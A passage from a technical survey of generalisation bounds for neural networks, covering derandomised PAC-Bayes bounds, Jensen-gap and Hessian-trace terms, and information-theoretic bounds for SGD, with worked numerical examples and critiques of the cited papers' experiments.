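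Neither kind of rescaling can change the outputs, the loss, the margins or the input Jacobian, because these depend only on the function the network computes. The parameter Jacobian and the interlayer Jacobians of hidden layers depend on how the network represents that function, so rescaling can change them. Layer rescaling does not change the product of spectral norms, but rescaling single units can make it arbitrarily large.

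The input Jacobian still depends on the units of the inputs and outputs. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and adjusting the first layer to match makes the Jacobian 255 times smaller without changing any prediction. The bound by Gat and colleagues accounts for this by multiplying the squared input gradient by the variance of the inputs. Dividing the input Jacobian by the margin removes its dependence on output scale, as it does for the product of spectral norms.

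## What does it cost to bound the trained network itself, without added noise?

A standard PAC-Bayes bound limits the average loss of a network with random noise in its weights, but people usually use the trained network without noise, and its loss can be higher than that average. For example, if a model with one weight $w$ outputs $w^2$ and the label is always 1, the squared loss $(w^2-1)^2$ is 1 at $w=0$. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 to the weight lowers the average loss to 0.69. A bound of 0.7 on the noisy model's average loss would therefore not hold for the model at $w=0$.

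The loss is higher at the centre here because $w=0$ is a local maximum. Training moves away from maxima of the training loss, but the loss on new data can have a local maximum where the training loss has a local minimum, and we can't detect this from the training sample.

One can avoid the problem by using a different predictor, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the trained network. One option is to draw the weights once from the posterior and keep them. Bounds exist for such a draw, but Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that they can fail because of an unlucky draw of the weights as well as an unlucky sample. Another option is to let many noisy copies of the network vote.

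### Using the margin

The bound by Neyshabur and colleagues does cover the trained network, because it leaves room for the noise in the margin. Suppose that the noise moves every output by less than $\gamma/4$. A margin is the difference between two outputs, so it changes by less than $\gamma/2$. If the trained network gets an example wrong, the noisy network's margin there is below $\gamma/2$. Conversely, if the noisy network has a margin of at most $\gamma/2$ on a training example, the trained network's margin is at most $\gamma$. Write $L_{D,\gamma/2}$ for the fraction of new examples with a margin of at most $\gamma/2$. Then

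$$L_D(w)\le\mathbb{E}_uL_{D,\gamma/2}(w+u)\le\mathbb{E}_u\widehat L_{\gamma/2}(w+u)+\text{PAC-Bayes cost}\le\widehat L_\gamma(w)+\text{PAC-Bayes cost}.$$

Gaussian draws are occasionally too large for this argument, so the proof removes them from the posterior. If at least half of the draws remain, the KL divergence grows from $\mathrm{KL}$ to at most $2(\mathrm{KL}+1)$. With 10,000 examples and a divergence of 200, this raises the complexity term in the PAC-Bayes bound from 0.10 to 0.14. The larger increase comes from requiring a draw to be harmless at every allowed input, which brings the product of spectral norms into the bound.

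Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, weaken the requirement. For each input, most draws must be harmless, but the harmful draws can differ from one input to the next. With two classes, the network has a single output, and its second-order expansion in the weights has a linear and a quadratic term. The linear term is Gaussian with standard deviation at most $\sigma G$, where $G$ is the largest norm of the parameter Jacobian. A fixed matrix $H_*$ limits the Hessian of the output, and hence the quadratic term. For one choice of a free constant, the result is

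$$L_D(w)\le1.39\,\widehat L_\gamma(w)+\frac2n\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)+9.55\,e^{-E},$$

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\gamma^2}{2\sigma^2G^2},\;\frac{\gamma^2}{8\sigma^4\|H_*\|_F^2},\;\frac{\gamma}{4\sigma^2\|H_*\|_{\mathrm{op}}}\right),$$

provided that $\gamma>2\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}H_*$. (They write the KL term with half this factor, but their formula for the divergence is twice the usual one.) The last term accounts for draws that change the margin too much.

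In the two-weight network $f_w(x)=w_1w_2x$ with $w=(2,3)$ and $x=1$, the output is 6 and the Jacobian norm is $\sqrt{13}$. If we use this measured norm for $G$ and set $\gamma=5$, the last term is 0.20 at $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.000002 at $\sigma=0.25$. These values don't depend on the number of examples.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues object that this residual term doesn't vanish as the sample grows. That is true for a fixed noise level $\sigma$, but $\sigma$ can depend on the sample size $n$ as long as we choose it before seeing the data. If $\sigma^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln n$, the residual can fall like $1/n$, while the KL divergence for priors and posteriors of equal variance grows only by a factor of order $\ln n$.

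The worst-case constants are a bigger problem. Banerjee, Chen and Zhou assume that $G$ and $H_*$ hold for all weights and inputs. Even the two-weight network has no finite $G$ unless one restricts the weights in advance, because its Jacobian $(w_2x,w_1x)$ grows with the weights.

Measured curvature enters only through the posterior. The noise variance for each weight is the smaller of $\sigma^2$ and one over the corresponding diagonal entry of the loss Hessian. The KL divergence is then at most

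$$\frac12\sum_j\ln\max\big(1,\sigma^2H_{jj}\big)+\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

so a weight with curvature below $1/\sigma^2$ adds nothing to the sum. Banerjee, Chen and Zhou call their bound scale-invariant because rescaling the prior and posterior together leaves the divergence unchanged. But a prior fixed before training can't follow a later rescaling of the trained weights.

For ReLU networks, they replace $\gamma$ in the training error with a larger margin, to allow for units that the noise switches on or off. With $m$ layers, the extra amount is at least $2G\|w\|$. This makes the bound vacuous. Without biases, multiplying all the weights by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^m$, and Euler's theorem for such functions gives

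$$|f_w(x)|=\frac1m\big|\langle w,\nabla_wf_w(x)\rangle\big|\le\frac{G\|w\|}{m}.$$

No training example can therefore have a margin of $2G\|w\|$, so the margin error is always 1. Banerjee, Chen and Zhou suggest scaling up the weights to reach the larger margin, but this also increases $G$.

*On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes* (Biggs and Guedj, 2021) gives a general method that works whenever the random predictions concentrate around some value. One example is a network with a single hidden layer of $K$ units and erf activation, a smooth S-shaped function that runs from $-1$ to 1. When the inputs are normalised, erf is exactly the average output of a unit that takes the sign of a noisy weighted sum, so the network without noise is the average of many noisy sign units.

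Let $U$ and $V$ be the hidden and output weights, $U_0$ a reference point chosen in advance, and $V_{\max}$ the largest absolute output weight. In the explicit version that Lemire Paquin and colleagues work out, the main cost term is

$$\frac{K\ln n}{\gamma^2n}\Big(34\,V_{\max}^2\,\|U-U_0\|_F^2+47\,\|V\|_F^2\Big),$$

and the residual is $1/n$, with the logarithm in the main term. The bound contains no measured derivatives, and the width $K$ appears as a factor.

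### The Jensen gap

*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* takes a route without margins, so it also covers regression. For a function $f$ of the weights and noise $\sigma u$, where the coordinates of $u$ are independent standard Gaussians, define the Jensen gap

$$\mathrm{Jen}[f](w)=f(w)-\mathbb{E}_uf(w+\sigma u).$$

The Jensen gap is positive if the noise lowers the average of $f$ and negative if the noise raises it. The gap is $1-0.69=0.31$ for the one-weight model and $-0.13$ for the two-weight network with label 6 at $\sigma=0.1$. To second order, the Jensen gap of the training loss is $-\sigma^2/2$ times the Hessian trace.

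By definition, $L_D(w)$ equals the noisy population loss plus $\mathrm{Jen}[L_D](w)$, and the noisy training loss equals $L_S(w)-\mathrm{Jen}[L_S](w)$. Inserting both into the PAC-Bayes bound gives

$$L_D(w)\le L_S(w)+\mathrm{Jen}[L_D](w)-\mathrm{Jen}[L_S](w)+\text{PAC-Bayes cost}.$$

The PAC-Bayes theorem is the only inequality used here, so removing the noise changes the bound on the generalisation gap by exactly the difference between the two Jensen gaps. If noise raises the training loss by 0.13 and the population loss by 0.12, removing it adds 0.01 to that bound.

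If the loss is convex in the weights, noise can't lower its average, so $\mathrm{Jen}[L_D]$ is at most zero and can be dropped. But dropping it leaves the whole 0.13 in the bound, and more data may not reduce it. If both gaps are kept, they can nearly cancel. Ju, Li and Zhang used a similar cancellation for fine-tuned networks, but they had to bound a Taylor remainder, which the exact decomposition avoids.

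### How Jacobians and Hessians enter

The trained weights depend on the sample, so we can't treat the difference between the gaps as an ordinary sampling error. Lemire Paquin and colleagues use the Rademacher complexity of the Jensen gaps to bound this difference simultaneously for all weights with norm at most $R$. This requires knowing how much the gap at one example can change with the weights.

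Let $F_i(w)$ be the Jensen gap of the loss at example $i$, $J_i(w)$ the parameter Jacobian, and $g_i(w)$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. If $\tilde w=w+\sigma u$ denotes the noisy weights, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla F_i(w)=\mathbb{E}_u\Big[J_i(w)^\top\big(g_i(w)-g_i(\tilde w)\big)+\big(J_i(w)-J_i(\tilde w)\big)^\top g_i(\tilde w)\Big].$$

The first term measures how noise changes the slope of the loss. Noise moves the outputs by roughly $\sigma$ times the Jacobian, and the slope changes by at most $\beta$ times that movement, where $\beta$ is the smoothness constant of the loss in the outputs. The Jacobian therefore appears in this term twice. The second term measures how noise changes the Jacobian, which depends on the second derivatives of the outputs. It also contains $\Lambda$, the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the outputs. The two parts of the loss Hessian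 contain the same quantities, but with the loss's actual curvature and slope instead of $\beta$ and $\Lambda$.

The resulting lemma says that, for any two allowed weight vectors with difference $v$,

$$\big(F_i(w+v)-F_i(w)\big)^2\le2\sigma^2\,v^\top\big(\beta^2A_iG_i+\Lambda^2B_i\big)v.$$

Here $G_i$ is a matrix at least as large as $J_i(w)^\top J_i(w)$ in every direction and for every allowed $w$. The number $A_i$ bounds how far noise moves the outputs. It is the largest value, over allowed $w$, of the average squared length of $J_i(w+t\sigma u)u$, where $t$ is uniform on $[0,1]$. The matrix $B_i$ is the corresponding bound for second derivatives. For every allowed $w$, it is at least as large as the average of $\sum_cH_{i,c}uu^\top H_{i,c}$, where $H_{i,c}$ is the Hessian of output $c$ at $w+t\sigma u$.

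The next step uses a Gaussian comparison. The Rademacher complexity is the expected maximum over $w$ of a random sum of the $F_i(w)$. After replacing the random signs with Gaussian numbers, which costs a factor of $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, the sum becomes a Gaussian process, a random function of $w$. The Sudakov–Fernique inequality says that if a second Gaussian process differs at least as much between every pair of points, its expected maximum is at least as large. The lemma lets us choose a linear process, $\langle g,M^{1/2}w\rangle$, where $g$ is now a standard Gaussian vector and $M$ is the sum over examples of the matrices in the lemma, including the factor $2\sigma^2$. On a ball of radius $R$, its maximum is $R\|M^{1/2}g\|$, which averages at most $R\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}M}$. Averaging over the training sample gives

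$$\mathcal J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nA_i\operatorname{tr}G_i,\qquad\mathcal H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\operatorname{tr}B_i,$$

and the complexity is at most $\sqrt\pi\,R\sigma\sqrt{(\beta^2\mathcal J+\Lambda^2\mathcal H)/n}$.

Theorem 5.1 combines this with a PAC-Bayes bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all weights with $\|w\|\le R$,

$$\begin{aligned}L_D(w)\le L_S(w)&+\underbrace{2\sqrt\pi\,\frac{R\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\beta^2\mathcal J+\Lambda^2\mathcal H}}_{\text{Jacobian–Hessian penalty}}+\underbrace{8b\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(8/\delta)}{n}}}_{\text{sampling penalty}}\\&+\underbrace{a\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}}_{\text{PAC-Bayes penalty}}.\end{aligned}$$

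The remaining symbols are:

- $a$, the width of an interval that contains every possible loss
- $b$, a number such that the Jensen gap is at most $b\sigma^2$ in absolute value at every possible example and for all allowed weights
- $P$, any prior fixed before seeing the data
- $Q$, the Gaussian with mean $w$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction

The radius $R$ and the noise level $\sigma$ also have to be fixed in advance, or chosen from a preset grid, which loosens the bound slightly. All three penalties go to zero as the sample grows if the other quantities stay bounded.

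### A linear classifier

For a linear classifier with $k$ classes, the outputs are $Wx$. The Jacobian doesn't depend on the weights and the second derivatives are zero, so $\mathcal H=0$. If the inputs have norm at most $r$, then $\mathcal J\le k^2r^4$ and $b=\beta kr^2/2$. A simpler argument also improves the constant $2\sqrt\pi$ to $2\sqrt2$. With the prior centred at zero and the same variance as the posterior, the bound is

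$$L_D(W)\le L_S(W)+\frac{2\sqrt2\,\beta R\sigma kr^2}{\sqrt n}+4\beta kr^2\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(8/\delta)}{n}}+a\sqrt{\frac{\|W\|_F^2/2\sigma^2+\ln(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

Take 10 classes, 50,000 examples, $R=r=\beta=a=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, and let $\|W\|_F=R$. The penalties are:

| Penalty | Value |
|---|---|
| Jacobian–Hessian | 0.013 |
| Sampling | 0.006 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.025 |
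| Total | 0.044 |

Removing the noise adds 0.018 to the bound, which is less than the PAC-Bayes penalty. More noise would reduce the PAC-Bayes penalty but raise the other two, and $\sigma=0.1$ is close to the best compromise.

The standard Rademacher bound gives about 0.058 for the same class if the loss has Lipschitz constant 1. The version that Lemire Paquin and colleagues use as their baseline has larger constants and gives 0.093, so part of their improvement over it comes from those constants. In their experiments with linear classifiers, their bound was tighter than the Rademacher bound at moderate $R$ and similar to it at larger $R$. A sharper form of their bound stayed tighter for every $R$ they tried on MNIST.

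The penalties total 0.044, but the training loss still makes the bound on the error rate large. To bound that rate, the loss must be at least 1 on every mistake. If its range is also 1, the loss is at its maximum at the boundary between classes, so its slope there must be zero. With $\beta=1$, it can fall by at most $d^2/2$ at a distance $d$ from the boundary. Outputs of norm at most 1 are never more than 0.75 from the boundary, so the training loss can't be below 0.72. Larger weights solve this problem but increase the penalties, which total about 0.35 at $R=\|W\|_F=10$ with the best noise level.

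### Averages over examples, suprema over weights

$\mathcal J$ and $\mathcal H$ are averages over the training examples, so one unusual image can't dominate them as it can dominate the maximum in Wei and Ma's first theorem. But the quantities they average still take a supremum over the weights in a ball of radius $R$, so they describe the worst network in the ball rather than the trained one. The difference can be enormous for a deep network, though it doesn't affect the Jacobian of a linear classifier, which is the same for all weights.

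In the five-layer example, any ball around zero that contains the network with $\operatorname{diag}(10,1)$ also contains its counterpart with $\operatorname{diag}(1,10)$, whose derivatives with respect to the weights that act on the second coordinate are 10,000 times larger on the same data. (The theorem needs smooth activations, but rounding off the ReLU's kink doesn't remove this difference.)

The matrix $G_i$ can also reintroduce a dependence on the number of weights. Consider a network with one input, $K$ linear hidden units and one output, $f_w(x)=\sum_{j=1}^Kv_ju_jx$, at $x=1$. Its Jacobian contains the same numbers as the weight vector in a different order, so its squared norm is at most $R^2$ for every network in the ball. But across the ball, the Jacobian can point in any direction with length $R$, so $G_i$ must be at least $R^2$ in each of $2K$ orthogonal directions, and its trace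 must be at least $2KR^2$. With 1,000 hidden units, the trace is at least 2,000 times the squared norm of any single Jacobian.

The number $b$ is another worst-case quantity. For networks with smooth activations, Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound it by a formula containing products of the layers' spectral norms. But in Theorem 5.1 we can simply set $b=a/\sigma^2$, because all losses lie in an interval of width $a$ and the Jensen gap therefore can't exceed $a$. The sampling penalty is then at most 0.11 for $a=1$, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence. No such simple limit exists for $\mathcal J$ and $\mathcal H$.

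### Width and batch size on MNIST

Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared their bound with the one by Biggs and Guedj on erf networks with one hidden layer. They trained the networks on MNIST with cross-entropy, but evaluated their own bound with a bounded loss,

$$2\sum_{j\ne y}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(z_j-z_y)}},$$

where $z_j$ is the score for class $j$ and $y$ is the correct class. This loss is at least 1 whenever the network makes a mistake, so a bound on it also limits the error rate. With ten classes it ranges from 0 to 18, which makes $a$ large. They chose the best $\tau$ and $\sigma$ from preset grids and paid for this choice in the bound.

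At the true sample size, both bounds equal 1, so neither guarantees anything. To compare them, Lemire Paquin and colleagues substituted a much larger $n$ into the formulas: 6 billion when they varied the batch size and 100 billion when they varied the width, although MNIST has only 60,000 training images. They still trained the networks on the real dataset, so the results show how the formulas' values change with width and batch size, and do not predict what a network trained on billions of images would do.

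They then fitted power laws. An exponent of 1 means a quantity doubles when the width or batch size doubles, and an exponent of 0 means it stays the same.

| Quantity | Width, learning rate 0.01 | Width, learning rate 0.05 | Batch size, learning rate 0.01 | Batch size, learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggs and Guedj's bound | 0.759 | 0.457 | −0.136 | −0.237 |
| Jensen-gap bound | 0.274 | 0.378 | 0.078 | −0.152 |
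| Test error | −0.045 | −0.107 | −0.026 | −0.024 |

At the lower learning rate, doubling the width lowers the test error by 3% but raises Biggs and Guedj's bound by 69% and the Jensen-gap bound by 21%. At the higher learning rate, the difference between the bounds is much smaller.

Batch size barely affects the test error. At the lower learning rate, the two bounds move in opposite directions. Lemire Paquin and colleagues suggest this may be because the Jacobian and Hessian quantities rise with larger batches. At the higher rate, the Jensen-gap bound falls mostly between batch sizes of 200 and 500, and its exponent from 500 to 2,000 is only 0.009.

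To find the source of the bound's growth with width, Lemire Paquin and colleagues held $\sigma$ and $\tau$ fixed at the lower learning rate. The factor $\sqrt{\beta^2\mathcal J+\Lambda^2\mathcal H}$ grew with width with an exponent of 0.110. Multiplying it by the weight norm raised the exponent to 0.232, and the rest of the bound had an exponent of 0.378. The derivative terms therefore grew more slowly than the other parts of the bound. They conclude that derandomised bounds should keep as many data-dependent quantities as possible, and they turn the Jacobian and Hessian terms into a training penalty.

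However, they replaced each supremum in $\mathcal J$ and $\mathcal H$ with the largest value observed during training, and estimated the averages over the noise from random draws. The largest observed value can be far below the supremum, so the result may be smaller than the theorem's bound and is not guaranteed to hold at any sample size. They acknowledge that these values are not certified upper bounds and make the evaluation optimistic. Restricting the class to the weights visited during training would not restore the guarantee, because the class would then depend on the sample.

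The replacement also affects the comparison of widths. In the network with linear hidden units, doubling $K$ doubles the smallest possible trace of $G_i$ even if no observed Jacobian grows, and an exponent calculated from observed Jacobians would not reflect this increase. Biggs and Guedj's formula needs no such replacement, so the experiment compares a valid bound with an optimistic estimate of another bound.

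### Differences between Hessian traces

Logistic regression is simple enough to control the supremum over weights rigorously. Nakakita (2024), in *Dimension-free uniform concentration bound for logistic regression*, starts from the same PAC-Bayes argument but writes the effect of noise as an integral. The noise grows gradually, as a Brownian motion that starts at the trained weights. While its variance $s$ rises from 0 to $\sigma^2$, the average loss changes at half the rate of the average Hessian trace:

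$$\mathbb{E}_uL(w+\sigma u)-L(w)=\frac12\int_0^{\sigma^2}\mathbb{E}_u\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L(w+\sqrt s\,u)\,ds.$$

This is Itô's formula, and it has no remainder. In the two-weight network, the average trace at variance $s$ is $26+4s$, so the integral gives $13\sigma^2+\sigma^4$, which is the exact rise in the loss. (Nakakita writes the trace as a Laplacian, the sum of the unmixed second derivatives.)

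Applying the formula to both the population and training losses gives

$$\mathrm{Jen}[L_D](w)-\mathrm{Jen}[L_S](w)=\frac12\int_0^{\sigma^2}\mathbb{E}_u\big[\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L_S(w+\sqrt s\,u)-\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L_D(w+\sqrt s\,u)\big]\,ds.$$

Removing the noise therefore adds a lot to the bound if the loss is more sharply curved on the training sample than on new data. A large Hessian trace adds nothing if it is equally large on both.

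In logistic regression, the trace at one example is $q(1-q)\|x\|^2$, where $q$ is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. It doesn't depend on the label and never exceeds $\|x\|^2/4$. Nakakita shows that, for noise variances up to 1, the expected supremum of the integrated difference over a ball of radius $R$ is at most $2R\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/n}$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the data distribution. In a deep network, limiting how fast the trace changes with the weights generally requires third derivatives. The lemma by Lemire Paquin and colleagues needs only second derivatives because it compares loss gradients with and without noise.

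Nakakita's final bound depends on the effective rank $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/\|\Sigma\|_{\mathrm{op}}$, which measures how many directions the inputs vary in substantially. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. If $R$ and $\|\Sigma\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ stay bounded, the training and population losses converge to each other over the whole ball whenever the effective rank divided by $n$ goes to zero. The classical argument needs an additional factor of $\ln n$ in this ratio.

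In an experiment with 3,000 weights and 1,000 examples, inputs with variances $1,1/2,\ldots,1/3000$ had an effective rank of 8.6. Logistic regression with $R=1$ classified 74.7% of the training examples and 71.3% of the test examples correctly. When all the variances were 1, the effective rank was 3,000, and accuracy was 100% on the training data and 64.5% on the test data. The effective rank therefore distinguishes two problems with the same number of weights, but the explicit constants in the bound are large. For the inputs with unequal variances, the bound on the difference between the training and population losses exceeds 10 at 95% confidence, whereas assigning both classes equal probability gives a loss of 0.69.

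## What do gradients and curvature along the training run add?

Most of the bounds so far do not depend on how training reached the final weights. Another group applies only to the networks that a particular algorithm produces, and uses gradients or Hessians measured during training. These bounds are small when the final weights depend only weakly on which examples were sampled.

### Information about the sample

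Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly moves the weights against the average loss gradient of a small batch of training examples. Its final weights $w$ depend on the sample $S$, and their mutual information measures how strongly. It is the average KL divergence between the distribution of the weights for a given sample and their distribution over all samples:

$$I(w;S)=\mathbb E_S\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{w|S}\,\|\,P_w).$$

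Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that

$$\big|\mathbb E[L_D(w)-L_S(w)]\big|\le c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(w;S)}{n}},$$

if the loss of any fixed network has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $c$. For a loss between 0 and 1, $c=\tfrac12$ is enough. With 50,000 examples, a mutual information of 1,000 then limits the gap to 0.1. The expectation covers both the sample and the randomness in training, so this is a limit on the average gap over many samples, not on the gap of one trained network.

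The mutual information between SGD's weights and the training sample can be infinite. With a fixed starting point and batch order, each sample $S$ leads to exactly one weight vector, so $P_{w|S}$ puts all its mass on a single point. If the weights vary continuously with the data, the divergence of $P_{w|S}$ from $P_w$ is then infinite. This can happen even when the output hardly depends on any one data point, as with the mean of 10,000 standard Gaussian numbers. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01, the same as the mean's own sampling error, reduces the mutual information between the mean and the numbers from infinity to $\tfrac12\ln2\approx0.35$.

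### A noisy copy of the run

Some training methods add noise to every update, but this usually makes the network fit its training data less well. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add the noise only in the proof. Next to the real run, with learning rates $\eta_k$ and batch gradients $g_k$, they define a fictitious one:

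$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta_kg_k,\qquad\tilde w_{k+1}=\tilde w_k-\eta_kg_k+\varepsilon_k,\qquad\varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_k^2I).$$

Both runs use gradients computed at the real weights, so the copy's final weights are the real ones plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sum_k\sigma_k^2$. The proof bounds the copy's generalisation gap using the mutual information between its weights and the training data, then removes the noise. Removing the noise adds the difference between two Jensen gaps, as in the derandomised bound by Lemire Paquin and colleagues, but here the difference is averaged over samples.

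The mutual information between the copy and the sample is at most the sum of the new information each update adds about the sample. Given all earlier noisy weights, the next update is a gradient step plus Gaussian noise. By the KL formula for Gaussians of equal variance, each step therefore adds at most $\eta_k^2/2\sigma_k^2$ times the average squared distance between its gradient and a reference gradient that does not depend on the sample.

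Neu and colleagues take the reference from a second run on fresh data. Two noisy runs can be at the same point while the real weights behind them differ, so their bound also contains a term for how much noise changes the population gradient. This term grows as the noise accumulates. Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, remove it by using a constant reference, the average gradient over all samples. With the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ at each of $K$ steps, and with the losses expanded to second order, their bound becomes

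$$\mathbb E[L_D(w_K)-L_S(w_K)]\lesssim\underbrace{\frac{c}{\sigma\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^K\eta_k^2V_k}}_{\text{trajectory term}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L_S(w_K)-\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L_D(w_K)\big]}_{\text{flatness term}},$$

where $V_k$ is the gradient variance, the average squared distance between the batch gradient at step $k$ and the reference.

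Wang and Mao drop the population trace by assuming that noise does not lower the population loss. Choosing the best $\sigma$ then gives

$$\frac32\left(\frac{c^2}{n}\,\Big(K\sum_{k=1}^K\eta_k^2V_k\Big)\,\mathbb E\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L_S(w_K)\right)^{1/3}.$$

For a loss between 0 and 1, this is the cube-root bound from the earlier section on the Hessian trace, with the squared distance $R^2$ from the centre of the prior replaced by $K\sum_k\eta_k^2V_k$.

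The replacement can greatly overstate how far the weights move. Suppose training on 50,000 examples takes 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient variance of 1, and ends at a trace of 100. Then $K\sum_k\eta_k^2V_k$ is 10,000 and the bound is 2.6. If the deviations at different steps were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the squared distance of the final weights from their average would be about 1. With 1 in place of 10,000, the formula gives 0.12.

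Neu and colleagues also give a bound that uses only the spread of the final weights and holds for any algorithm. They considered it much weaker for SGD, but their comparison first replaces the spread with a sum over steps, which ignores the cancellation between steps. Using the final weights did better in later measurements on ResNet-18, giving a trajectory term of about 0.01 instead of about 1.

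Wang and Mao calculated the Hessian trace for a two-layer ReLU network in which they trained only the first layer. The network had $h$ hidden units, output weights of $\pm1/\sqrt h$ and inputs of norm 1, and the loss was half the squared error. In this setup, the trace at an example is the fraction of hidden units active on that example. The bound is smaller when fewer units are active, and it doesn't explicitly contain the number of weights.

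They also estimated the bound for a small fully connected network on MNIST and for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The bound followed the trend of the true gap as they varied the width and the share of random labels, and it fell as the networks became wider. With noisy labels, the gradient variance first fell while training and test accuracy both improved. It then rose as the networks memorised wrong labels, and fell again once they had fitted most of those labels. The sum over training steps includes this peak, which can't be seen in the gradients at the end of training.

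### The wrong trend with batch size

Smaller batches often lead to flatter minima and better generalisation, but they also make gradients noisier. Neu and colleagues acknowledged that their bound improves with larger batches, contrary to practical experience. Peng and colleagues, in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, found the same problem with Wang and Mao's bound. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the true generalisation gap shrank as the batches became smaller, but the bound rose. Its flatness term partly followed the true gap, while its trajectory term rose.

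This follows from the formula because, for a fixed number of passes through the data, halving the batch size doubles the number of steps and roughly doubles the variance of each gradient. $K\sum_k\eta_k^2V_k$ then becomes about eight times as large, so the bound roughly doubles if the trace stays the same. The trace would have to fall to about an eighth to cancel the increase.

Measuring the curvature on new data led to the limit of minus infinity mentioned earlier, because the population trace was orders of magnitude larger than the training trace. Wang and Mao's bound also needs so much noise that the second-order expansion is doubtful. The best noise variance per step was about $1.5\times10^{-5}$. Over roughly 10,000 steps, this adds up to a standard deviation of 0.39 per weight, which is far larger than most weights in such a network.

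### The omniscient trajectory

Peng and colleagues therefore add another step to the proof. Before adding noise, they shift the final weights $w$ by a vector $v$ that may depend on the sample, the entire run and even the data distribution. Like the noise, this shift is used only in the proof. They call the shifted run an omniscient trajectory.

Let $\bar w$ be the average of the final weights over all samples, with the starting weights fixed. A shift that moved every network to $\bar w$ would remove all information about the sample. But it could also change the training loss and the population loss by different amounts, and the bound has to include that difference. With the best noise level, the theorem states

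$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E[L_D(w)-L_S(w)]\le{}&\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(L_S(w+v)-L_S(w))-(L_D(w+v)-L_D(w))\big]}_{\text{penalty for the shift}}\\&+\frac32\left(\frac{c^2}{n}\,\mathbb E\operatorname{tr}\big[\nabla^2L_S-\nabla^2L_D\big](w+v)\;\,\mathbb E\|w+v-\bar w\|^2\right)^{1/3}+r,\end{aligned}$$

where $r$ is the remainder of the Taylor expansion. To choose the shift, they approximate the losses by quadratics and minimise a weighted sum of the penalty and the remaining distance from $\bar w$. With $H=\nabla^2L_S(w)$, the solution is

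$$v=-(\kappa I+H)^{-1}\big(\kappa(w-\bar w)+\nabla L_S(w)-\nabla L_D(w)\big).$$

The positive number $\kappa$ is proportional to a free parameter $\lambda$. Apart from the gradient difference, the shift removes a fraction $\kappa/(\kappa+h)$ of the deviation from $\bar w$ in a direction with curvature $h$. For $\kappa=1$, this fraction is 99% at curvature 0.01 and 1% at curvature 100. Peng and colleagues conclude that networks generalise better if runs on different samples end up far apart only in flat directions.

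To test the bound, they trained six ResNet-18 networks for each setting, each on a different sixth of the CIFAR-10 training images, and measured the gap in cross-entropy. They tried $\lambda=1$, $10^3$ and $10^9$. With $\lambda=10^9$, the bound followed the true gap as they varied the batch size, learning rate, amount of data, label noise, width, depth and weight decay. They describe the bound as only a few per cent larger than the true gap.

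This close match is less impressive than it seems, because at such a large $\lambda$ the bound is almost the gap itself. Then $\kappa$ is far larger than any realistic curvature, so the shift moves every network practically to $\bar w$. The cube-root term vanishes, and the penalty becomes

$$\mathbb E[L_S(\bar w)-L_D(\bar w)]+\mathbb E[L_D(w)-L_S(w)].$$

The first expectation is zero because $\bar w$ does not depend on the sample. The second is the gap the theorem is meant to bound. Evaluating the formula at $\lambda=10^9$ is therefore nearly the same as measuring the gap on held-out data.

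Peng and colleagues report that nearly all of the bound came from the penalty, and that the trajectory term was only about $10^{-8}$. They regard the dependence on population gradients as the main limitation. The theorem also contains population Hessians, so evaluating it requires held-out data. The trajectory term still grows with the learning rate when it should shrink, probably because larger steps spread the final weights further apart, which outweighs the effect of flatter minima. This barely affects the total because the term is so small.

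The new bound works with much less noise. At $\lambda=10^9$, the total standard deviation per weight is about 0.0014, which makes the second-order expansion more credible.

The bounds by Neu and colleagues and by Wang and Mao still require the noise variances to be fixed before training. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* lets the shape of the noise depend on the history of the run. Its bound includes an extra term when the noise covariance in the actual run differs from that in the reference.

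### Replacing one training example

The shift has a clearer theoretical benefit for convex problems. For convex Lipschitz losses on a bounded set of weights, gradient descent can achieve an excess population loss of order $1/\sqrt n$, but on some of these problems the usual information-theoretic bounds do not go to zero. Peng and colleagues recover the $1/\sqrt n$ rate by shifting the weights to their average over runs that share all examples except one. The shifted weights contain no further information about that example, and the penalty depends on how much the final weights change when that example is replaced.

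An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example changes its result only slightly. Suppose two SGD runs start at the same weights and use the same batch order, but their training sets differ in one of the $n$ examples. If the loss has smoothness constant $\beta$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ on a shared example multiplies the distance between their weights by at most $1+\eta\beta$. A step on the replaced example can also increase that distance by as much as $2\eta$ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

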